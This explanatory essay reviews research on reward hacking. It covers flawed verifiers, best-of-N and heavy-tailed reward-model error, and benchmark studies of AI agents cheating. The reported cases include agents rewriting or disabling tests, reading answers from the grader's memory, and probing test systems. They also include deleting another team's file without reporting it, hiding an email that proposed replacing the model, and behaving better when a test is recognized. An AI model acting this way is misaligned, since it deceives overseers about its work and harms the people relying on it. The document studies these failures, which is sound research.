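Adding the missing test sometimes repairs a weak test suite, as it probably would for the copied disk image, but other tasks can be exploited in several separate ways. In one Terminal Wrench task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a fake display process, or by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected three. A test that blocked any one of these exploits would still leave the others available.

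Zeng and colleagues automated the repairs by having one model attack a verifier and another patch it, for up to 15 rounds. In a task that asked for a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, the attacker could at first replace the tests with its own. After a repair, it disabled the function that compared results. The patching model wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. After the last patch, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat, even though it could read the verifier's code. Across the 102 tasks, however, Claude still succeeded in 63 percent of such attempts, down from 99 percent.

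Patches can also make a verifier reject legitimate attempts. In the earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 percent after the repairs. Some verifiers cannot be fixed at all. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the test environment, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion, so the verifier cannot distinguish the two even though their true rewards differ.

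### Why slight errors go missing

In most of the cases above, someone noticed the problem at a particular point. The researchers training the StarCraft agents saw rewards going up and thought training was on track until they watched the agents play and saw them running out of bounds. The NetHack agent's success rate was high enough that somebody looked at what it was doing. In each case, a single recording was enough to show the problem.

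A slight bias produces no comparably visible failure. No single jargon-filled reply looks wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues detected the preference for jargon only by testing many matched pairs. People asked for surprising stories are unlikely to think of such a result.

Uneven reporting can greatly distort a catalog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 faulty rewards, 100 have a loophole and 900 have a slight bias. If researchers notice and report 20 of the loopholes but only one of the biases, loopholes make up 95 percent of the catalog's 21 entries, although they are only 10 percent of the faults.

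Catalogs also overrepresent errors that training amplifies. Most accounts describe what a policy did after optimization, when the exploit had become its main behavior, as with the circling boat in CoastRunners. Errors that training doesn't amplify are seldom reported, whatever their size. But catalogs can also miss loopholes, because developers who find one early, fix it and restart training may never mention it.

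Pooling several collections doesn't solve these problems. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, combines 92,761 examples from eleven data sets, but it can only contain the kinds of behavior those data sets recorded.

Catalogs can still disprove general claims. The Astropy case, for example, shows that some verifiers need more than one patch, but not how common those verifiers are.

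### What a fair sample would require

To estimate how often errors are concentrated, researchers would have to choose which rewards to study before knowing whether any had failed. They might draw 200 at random from all the reward functions, reward models and verifiers that a company used in a year. They would have to keep those that caused no trouble in the sample.

For each grader, the researchers would then draw outputs at random from a stated policy, preferably once before training and once after. They would have to estimate the true reward for every sampled output, including those with unremarkable scores, and record the size and direction of each error. Catalogs of exploits contain only outputs that scored too high, so they omit errors such as a verifier rejecting a correct answer. Random draws will usually miss very rare errors, so the researchers would also need to search for those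 deliberately, keep the results separate, and state the number of attempts.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a report of reward hacking should state, including the unit being counted, whether the model could inspect the tests, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed. It also advises against combining different mechanisms into one rate. For example, padding an answer and rewriting a test suite are both reward hacking, but the average of their frequencies would not show how often either one happens.

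Terminal Wrench comes closest to this standard because it fixed the set of tasks before searching for hacks and published the failed attacks along with the successful ones. But every attacker had instructions to cheat, and the attacks were designed to find wrong outputs that pass, not correct outputs that fail. The data therefore cannot show what share of an ordinary policy's outputs the verifiers score wrongly.

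## What reward models get wrong among their highest scores

A more direct test than any catalog is to have a reward model score a large pool of outputs that researchers can mark right or wrong, then check whether the highest-scoring ones are right, because those are the outputs optimization favors.

The easiest kind of optimization to analyze is *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Developers use it to get better answers from a finished model. It leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger N means stronger optimization.

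### Which scores best-of-N selects

If we rank all of a policy's outputs by proxy reward, each one gets a quantile *u* between 0 and 1. An output at 0.99 scores higher than 99 percent of the policy's outputs. Q(*u*) is the average true reward of outputs at quantile *u*. For a good reward model, Q keeps rising up to *u* = 1. A reward model has a bad upper tail if Q falls to a low value near *u* = 1.

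A random output is equally likely to land at any quantile, so all N draws fall below *u* with probability *u*^N. That is also the probability that the winner falls below *u*. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density, N*u*^(N−1), and averaging the true reward over this density gives

value of best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) N*u*^(N−1) d*u*

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula, which comes from earlier work. When N is 1, the density is flat, so every quantile counts equally. When N is 64, about 47 percent of the winners come from the top 1 percent.

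Suppose that an output's true reward equals its quantile, except that the top 0.1 percent of outputs are worthless.

| N | Winners from the top 0.1 percent | Value without the flaw | Value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.909 | 0.899 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.990 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.999 | 0.367 |

The flaw lowers the average true reward by only 0.001. It has little effect at N = 10, but at N = 1,000 it ruins most selections and does worse than picking an output at random. In general, a flaw confined to the top share δ of outputs can affect at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the selections. This bound is close to Nδ when N is small and approaches 100 percent once N is several times larger than 1/δ.

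Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. With the one-flaw grader from the earlier example, best-of-10,000 returns the overrated output about 63 percent of the time, whether its score is 12 points too high or a hundredth of a point too high. In training with a KL penalty, by contrast, the size of the error matters a great deal.

The N at which performance peaks also indicates where Q starts to fall. One more draw changes the result only if it beats all the earlier ones. The probability that N draws fall below *u* and the next one lands above it is *u*^N(1 − *u*), which is largest at *u* = N ÷ (N + 1). If performance peaks at N = 3, Q probably starts to fall near the 75th percentile, and if it peaks at N = 999, near the 99.9th. Gui and colleagues also prove that the value of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere.

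### Light and heavy tails

Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error that is independent of the true reward. A very high score may come from a very good output or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, only 0.9 percent of those above 4 points also exceed 5, and the share that exceeds a threshold by another point keeps falling as the threshold rises. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, that share is constant (37 percent if the scale is 1 point). If the probability of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³, the distribution is heavy-tailed and the share grows, from 51 percent at a threshold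 of 4 points to 93 percent at 40.

The next table gives the probability that an output with a given score is good, assuming that half of the outputs are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). The heavy-tailed column uses Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard example whose tail falls as 1/*x*³.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
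|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad output needs an error of 10 points to score 10, while a good one needs only 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the output is almost certainly good. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the output is good.

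Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for bounded true rewards. As N grows, the true reward from best-of-N approaches the maximum if the error is normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum if the error is Laplace, and eventually returns to the average if the error is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, if any N beats a random choice, there is a best N, and sampling beyond it lowers the true reward.

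This applies even if heavy-tailed errors are rare. If a reward model had heavy-tailed error on one output in a million and normally distributed error on the rest, the true quality of the outputs that best-of-N picks would still fall back to the average, though perhaps only at an enormous N.

A higher correlation between proxy and true reward postpones the decline. In one set of simulations, Gui and colleagues used very heavy-tailed errors and true rewards between about −1.7 and 1.7. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-N peaked at N = 12 and lost 0.50 points by N = 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and lost 0.30 points.

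In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result about training with a KL penalty. If the error makes proxy rewards heavy-tailed under the reference policy while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward than it gets. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

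For example, suppose that a score above *x* has probability 1/*x*³ under the reference policy. A new policy that scores above 1,000 one percent of the time raises the average score by at least 10 points, at a KL of about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10 points, but its KL is only about 0.0003, so the rarer and more extreme hack requires a smaller departure from the reference policy. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a KL of at least 50.

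In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which responds more strongly when an improbable output becomes much more probable. One version gives about 11.5 for the first policy in the example and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme hack now receives a larger penalty. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can grow.

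Optimizing a measure with heavy-tailed error does not always leave things worse than not optimizing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, despite its name.

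Scores from the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, though its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

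### When bad outputs have the noisiest scores

The reassuring results for light tails assume that error is independent of true reward, which is rarely the case. For example, a program that rewrites its own tests passes them without doing the work, so its low true reward makes its error large. Kwa and colleagues accept that the assumption seems false in practice. They suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains why true reward fell under optimization in earlier experiments, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed.

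Even normally distributed errors can make the highest scores misleading if scores vary more among bad outputs than good ones. Suppose that half of the outputs are good, with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half are bad, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 4 then has a 90 percent chance of being good. The chance falls to 67 percent at a score of 6, 23 percent at 7, and 2 percent at 8.

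Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward, best-of-N sampling ends up choosing outputs from the level of true reward where the errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, enough sampling makes best-of-N worse than a random choice. They simulated six cases in which worse outputs had noisier scores. Performance fell in four of them by N = 512, and in the worst case it ended below random selection. One of the proxies that failed still ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly.

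Kwa and colleagues give an example of how reducing a proxy's error can make its highest-scoring outputs worse. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. On average, a fifth of any score is then true reward, so outputs with higher scores are better on average. If the error is removed from every output whose true reward is above 1 or below −1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but almost all of the highest scores now belong to ordinary outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of these outputs tends to 0 as the score increases. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, but either way the average levels off instead of continuing to rise with the score.

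In 2025, theorists dropped the independence assumption and reported that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. They also gave a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimization does occur. The light-tailed result must rely on further conditions, because the two examples above have light tails and still fail. One therefore has to know which outputs have the large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

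### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues looked for bad upper tails in public data with known correct answers. Four language models from 2024 wrote the responses, 32 to each of roughly 500 prompts per task. The five tasks are competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, following precise instructions, and short Python programs. Pairing each task with 13 reward models gives 65 combinations.

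For each prompt, the researchers took the four responses with the highest scores and compared their share of correct answers with the share among all 32. The top four were correct more often in 59 of the 65 pairs and less often in the other six, all of which involved Python programs.

| Reward model, on Python programs | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Top four compared with all 32, in percentage points | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in percentage points |
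|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus clearly shows the classic pattern, in which selection helps at first and then hurts. With InternLM2-7B, Starling and Nemotron, any selection is worse than taking a random response. The smaller InternLM2 model follows the same pattern, but its loss, like Skywork's, is less certain.

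These failures look too common to be a few rare loopholes in otherwise sound reward models. Four of the six models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and the other two did only slightly better than chance. A peak at N = 2 also means the problems start near the 67th percentile, far below the highest scores.

The wrong programs with the highest scores were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer, and more of them had valid syntax and a description of what the function does. This is consistent with a general tendency to score polished code higher, which would slightly affect the scores of many outputs. The comparison is descriptive, so it doesn't prove that polish caused the high scores.

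The starting policy also mattered. When Eurus scored programs written by Llama-3-8B, the four it ranked highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than the average response. With the same task and reward model, Claude 3 Haiku's top four were correct 12.7 points less often than its average response. In the other five pairs of task and reward model, the highest-scoring responses were also better than average for some policies and worse for others.

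### How well ordinary accuracy predicts failure

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Gui and colleagues argue that this measure can miss errors among the highest scores, because an average over all pairs hardly depends on the top 1 percent. Their simulated proxy had such errors even though it ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. Results from real reward models support the argument much less.

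To test this, the researchers split each pair's data in half. They used one half to check the upper tail and, if it was bad, to choose a lower limit on N. They used the other half to measure whether the limit improved accuracy. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, for a total of 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight of which involved Python programs.

They then measured how well different measures predicted those nine cases using AUC, the probability that a measure assigns more risk to a randomly chosen case that failed than to one that did not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Checking the top four responses gave an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy gave 0.972. This difference could be due to chance, and with only nine failures, either measure could still be modestly better.

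Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to trust ranking accuracy up to a point. They measure success by how often the selected output beats a random one. If the reward model ranks most pairs from the reference policy correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as any selection method can. But even with good ranking accuracy, reward hacking can occur when N is too large.

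A measure that used only the spread of the highest scores, without checking any answers, had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than chance. This result also limits what one can learn from the shape of a score distribution, as in Kwa and colleagues' tests on Starling, because a wide upper tail is harmless if good outputs fill it.

A sample of 32 responses is too small to reveal much about very rare errors. At N = 32, a flaw in the top 0.1 percent affects at most 3 percent of selections. Gui and colleagues prove that performance up to any given N cannot rule out a later decline. The 59 sound pairs are therefore evidence against large flaws in the top eighth of the scores, but those pairs could still have a loophole that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

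The researchers also tested four other reward models on mathematics problems, drawing 256 answers to each problem. Accuracy did not clearly decline for any of the models when they received the question and answer in the normal way. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at about N = 3 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unusual format may have mattered more than the missing question.

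### Ten thousand responses per problem

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used far more responses, from a public data set with 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored every response.

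They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, the averages largely decide the contest when N is small and the spreads decide it when N is large. The wrong responses catch up at roughly

N* = exp((difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Correct responses had the higher average score in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent of cases, correct responses had the higher average and wrong ones had the larger variance, the combination that eventually leads to failure in this model. Yano and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking is frequent in practice.

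The variances don't fully support that conclusion. Even if the scores are normal, the crossing point N* may be too large to reach in practice. For one Skywork reward model on grade-school mathematics, N* is roughly 120, based on the published averages and variances. For the same model on harder problems answered by a weak language model, the variances are 19 and 20, and N* has hundreds of digits.

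The extra variance may also be harmless if it lies among the low scores. On the grade-school problems, the scores of wrong responses were skewed toward low values for all six reward models. Much of their larger variance therefore comes from responses with very low scores, which best-of-N never selects, so the upper tail can be thinner than the variance suggests.

Measured accuracy fits this more cautious reading. With the Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over all problems rose from 33 percent at N = 32 to 39 percent at N = 8,192. For three other reward models it rose by 3 to 5 points. Accuracy collapsed only in the subset of cases where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking:

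| Cases, with the Skywork 8B reward model | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 4,096 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 39.5% |
| Cases with reward hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% |

Most of the fall in the second row comes after N = 1,024, so the wrong responses that cause it probably score in roughly the top 0.1 percent. Rare, overrated outputs would produce this pattern, and a test with 32 responses could not have detected them. However, part of the pattern comes from how the test was set up. The subset contains cases chosen because hacking occurred, and when N is close to the size of the pool, the result for each problem depends on its few highest-scoring responses.

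Yano and colleagues also tried to detect hacking from the scores alone. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumed that the higher one contained the correct responses, and stopped sampling when the lower one seemed about to overtake it. In the hacking cases with the same reward model, this raised accuracy at N = 8,192 from 4.9 to 8.6 percent, but stopping at N = 256 would have given 16 percent.

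Both studies find that wrong answers can win at large N when their scores spread more widely, and that selection helps on average for most combinations of task and reward model. Their findings on how common failure is seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things. Gui and colleagues call bad tails rare after averaging over hundreds of prompts at N = 32, while Yano and colleagues count individual problems where the score variances suggest eventual failure. A reward model can overrate a wrong answer on many problems and still improve the average if it gains more on the others.

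## Whether cheating is bunched in a few tasks

An AI agent that cheats in 5 percent of its test runs may cheat constantly on a few badly built tasks or occasionally on nearly every task. Evaluators often publish only the average, so readers cannot tell which is happening.

Two suites of 100 programming tasks could both have an average cheating rate of 5 percent but need different fixes. In the first, five tasks have a loophole that the agent uses every time, and the other 95 have none. Repairing those five graders would end the cheating. In the second, every task has a loophole that the agent uses one time in 20, so ending the cheating would take 100 repaired graders or a different agent.

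Results for each task help show whether cheating is bunched only if the evaluator runs each task several times. With one run per task, about five tasks show cheating in either suite. With five runs per task, cheating appears in the same five tasks of the five-flaw suite in all five runs. In the all-flawed suite, it appears in about 23 tasks, usually in only one of the five runs.

Evaluations like these test finished models, which receive no reward for their scores, so their cheating rates are only indirect evidence about errors in the training rewards. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats cheating on a test as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training.

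### Results that differ sharply by task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run.

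In one example, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer the grader had already computed and returned that. It also disabled a function that the grader needed to time the program properly.

METR suggests several reasons for the gap between the suites. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the two suites used different software to connect the model to its tools.

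Part of the gap may come from how METR looked for cheating. On RE-Bench, staff inspected unusually high scores, found cheating in three families of tasks, and then read every run in those families, which turned up many failed attempts to cheat. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so suspiciously high ones don't stand out, and METR relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs for review. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, it found five cases of cheating: two with both methods, two with only the language model, and one with only the score check. METR therefore warns that its figures may be significant underestimates.

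In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results by both model and task, so readers can see whether several models cheat on the same task or one model cheats on many.

In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect of the attack, such as whether the server has stopped responding. GPT-4o passed one task without using the vulnerability, by sending the server random data until it went offline. CAISI found such shortcuts in several of the 15 tasks, and in at least three tasks multiple models had found them. Since models from different developers cheated on the same tasks, flaws in those tasks probably explain most of why the cheating is bunched.

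The results differ on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem. For example, it disabled a failing check instead of correcting the cause. CAISI found no such cases in the other four models it examined, so this pattern depends more on the model. However, CAISI ran each task only once per model, and five cases are too few to show whether o4-mini would cheat on the same tasks again.

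### What an average can still reveal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in tests where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string, called a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the system that runs the test. None of the prompts asked the models to cheat.

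Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are fairly close, but models with similar rates can differ widely in how their cheating is spread across tasks. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to 67 of 475 runs. If those 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks (a hypothetical split), the 67 could come from as few as 14 tasks or as many as 67. AISI gives no breakdown by task. It also describes the rates as lower bounds, because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some.

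The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI security firm Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The published rate is the average over the 25 scenarios, so a high rate rules out the most concentrated pattern, in which agents cheat in only one scenario.

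A scenario's cheating rate can't exceed 100 percent, so an average of 62.8 percent over 25 scenarios means the model cheated in at least 16 of them (0.628 × 25 = 15.7, rounded up). The same calculation gives a minimum for the other models.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
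| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash must therefore cheat across most of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's average could come from a 20 percent cheating rate in one scenario and none elsewhere, or from a rate of 0.8 percent everywhere. Five runs of a variant are also too few to show that a model doesn't cheat on that variant. If a model cheats on it 20 percent of the time, there is a 33 percent chance that it won't cheat in any of the five runs.

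Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The gap between the models is partly due to how careful they are with other people's work, and fixing a grader would not necessarily change that.

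### One model with two bad environments, and many models with several

The clearest recent case of bunching is an early result from HoneyBench, a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing. Each of its environments is a honeypot that deliberately offers the agent a way to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate near zero in almost every environment, but two environments had a substantial number of cheating runs, which raised its average to roughly 10 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next-lowest average, at about 30 percent.

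At first peralice suspected that the graders had produced false alarms, because Fable's own reports sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in those reports differed slightly from the ones in Fable's code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. Someone who had dismissed those two environments as faulty would have concluded that Fable never cheated. The post describes its findings as very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

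A broader suite points the other way. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want:

- **Sales.** The model has not met its quota and can reach it only by recording invalid sales.
- **Data entry.** One of the task files is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose check.
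- **Programming, easy and hard.** One of the tests expects a wrong output, so an honest solution fails.
- **Customer service.** The model can withhold a rating link from angry customers.
- **Email assistant.** The model can hide an email that recommends replacing it.
- **Multiple choice, in two versions.** The prompt tells the model that a wrong answer, or a harmful action, will earn a high reward.

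Every frontier model tested cheated at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 cheated the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. The average rate was highest in easy programming, sales and the multiple-choice questions with a rewarded wrong answer, but the ranking of settings varied by model. In most settings, at least one model had a low rate, so the opportunity to cheat did not alone determine how often a model cheated.

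Some measurements compare two conditions instead of labeling individual runs. In customer service, for example, the score is how much more often the model omits the rating link for angry customers than for friendly ones. A model that forgets the link equally often with both scores zero, so forgetfulness isn't mistaken for cheating. However, the score doesn't show which conversations involved cheating.

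The suite is good evidence that a willingness to cheat can extend well beyond programming. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary tasks have flaws, because the researchers put an opportunity to cheat into every setting.

### A flaw and the choice to use it

When each task has the same number of runs, the rate of successful cheating is the product of two shares:

successful cheating rate = (share of tasks with a usable flaw) × (share of runs on those tasks in which the model finds and uses it)

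The model cheats on 5 percent of tasks in both suites. In the five-flaw suite, 5 percent of tasks are flawed and the model cheats on all of them, while in the all-flawed suite every task is flawed and it cheats on 5 percent. The share of tasks that are flawed depends on the graders and their environments, but the share of flawed tasks on which the model cheats depends on the model, its instructions and how easy the flaw is to find.

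Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the company deliberately gave agents internet access. This offered plenty of ways to cheat, but fewer than 1 percent of the runs it first reported showed signs of cheating. The company later tightened the restrictions because of Claude Fable 5. In one run, that model guessed that its task corresponded to a change already made in a public project, then checked whether it could go online to see the real solution.

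The measured rate of cheating can vary widely on the same tasks, as it has on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges taken from past competitions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an earlier government finding of cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench logs and reports a new test of 22 models on 23 of the challenges, in which the models cheated or tried to in 33.0 percent of runs. They passed 41.5 percent of runs on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating.

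Several differences help explain the gap. The new test gave its agents web search tools, used newer models and counted failed attempts. Its baseline prompt also did not restrict web searches, so some people would call looking up a published solution resourceful rather than dishonest.

Changing only the instructions gives better evidence about the model's choice because it leaves the flaws unchanged. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. The cheating that remained involved less web searching and more probing of the systems that ran the test, and four models cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without them.

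The effect of such instructions varies by task, even among tasks that all have exploitable flaws. In the eight-setting suite, telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced cheating to nearly zero in sales but made much less difference in programming. METR tried several instructions on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect.

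Models can try to cheat even when a task has no flaw. In a programming task that METR used, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. CAISI found that every model it tested tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the tests, although the benchmark restores them before grading. AISI describes a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. A model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

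AISI's rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent count attempts to cheat, while CAISI's task counts for CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified include only successes. The two aren't directly comparable, because the number of successes depends on the quality of the grader as well as the model's inclination to cheat.

One way to separate the two is to put a known flaw in every task, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does with command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. A program can reliably detect when a model uses one of the planted flaws. Because every task has a flaw, any remaining variation in cheating between tasks must come from how easily the model finds each flaw and whether it uses it. Such a test cannot estimate how many flaws the original benchmark has.

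### Tests that models recognize

A low cheating rate in a test may also mean that the model detected the test. To check this, peralice took one honeypot in which Fable 5.2 cheated and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

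The added line did not change the flaw. If Fable 5.2 can recognize some tests without being told, its cheating rate there may be closer to 7 percent than to 34. This could also make cheating look more bunched than it is. A model that cheats whenever a task looks real might never cheat in the obvious honeypots and cheat only in the few convincing ones. The two HoneyBench environments with substantial cheating might be the convincing ones, though the post does not test this.

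For comparison with the honeypots, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose grader had accidental flaws, and raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. The model cheated, partly by doing much of its work outside the function that the grader measured. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, despite scoring much lower on the honeypots. One task can't establish a rate, but this result is a reason to distrust near-zero results on honeypots.

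Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of testing often affects a model's choices. An investigator using tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

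Tests can also overstate cheating. METR notes that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. But METR thought the model could probably tell the story was contrived.

### What audits of the graders add

An auditor can check directly whether a task's grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work, instead of guessing from a model's behavior. This can find errors even if no model has exploited them.

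On SWE-bench Verified, incomplete tests seem much more common than blatant attempts to exploit them. CAISI found that o4-mini exploited the tests in about 1 percent of the tasks and that four other models never did. But in the *SWE-Proof* audit described earlier, about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests failed an additional one. The two figures have different denominators, and some of those fixes may be acceptable.

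Each missing test is a local flaw, and someone has to write each test separately. Such flaws can still be common across tasks, as *Terminal Wrench* also found.

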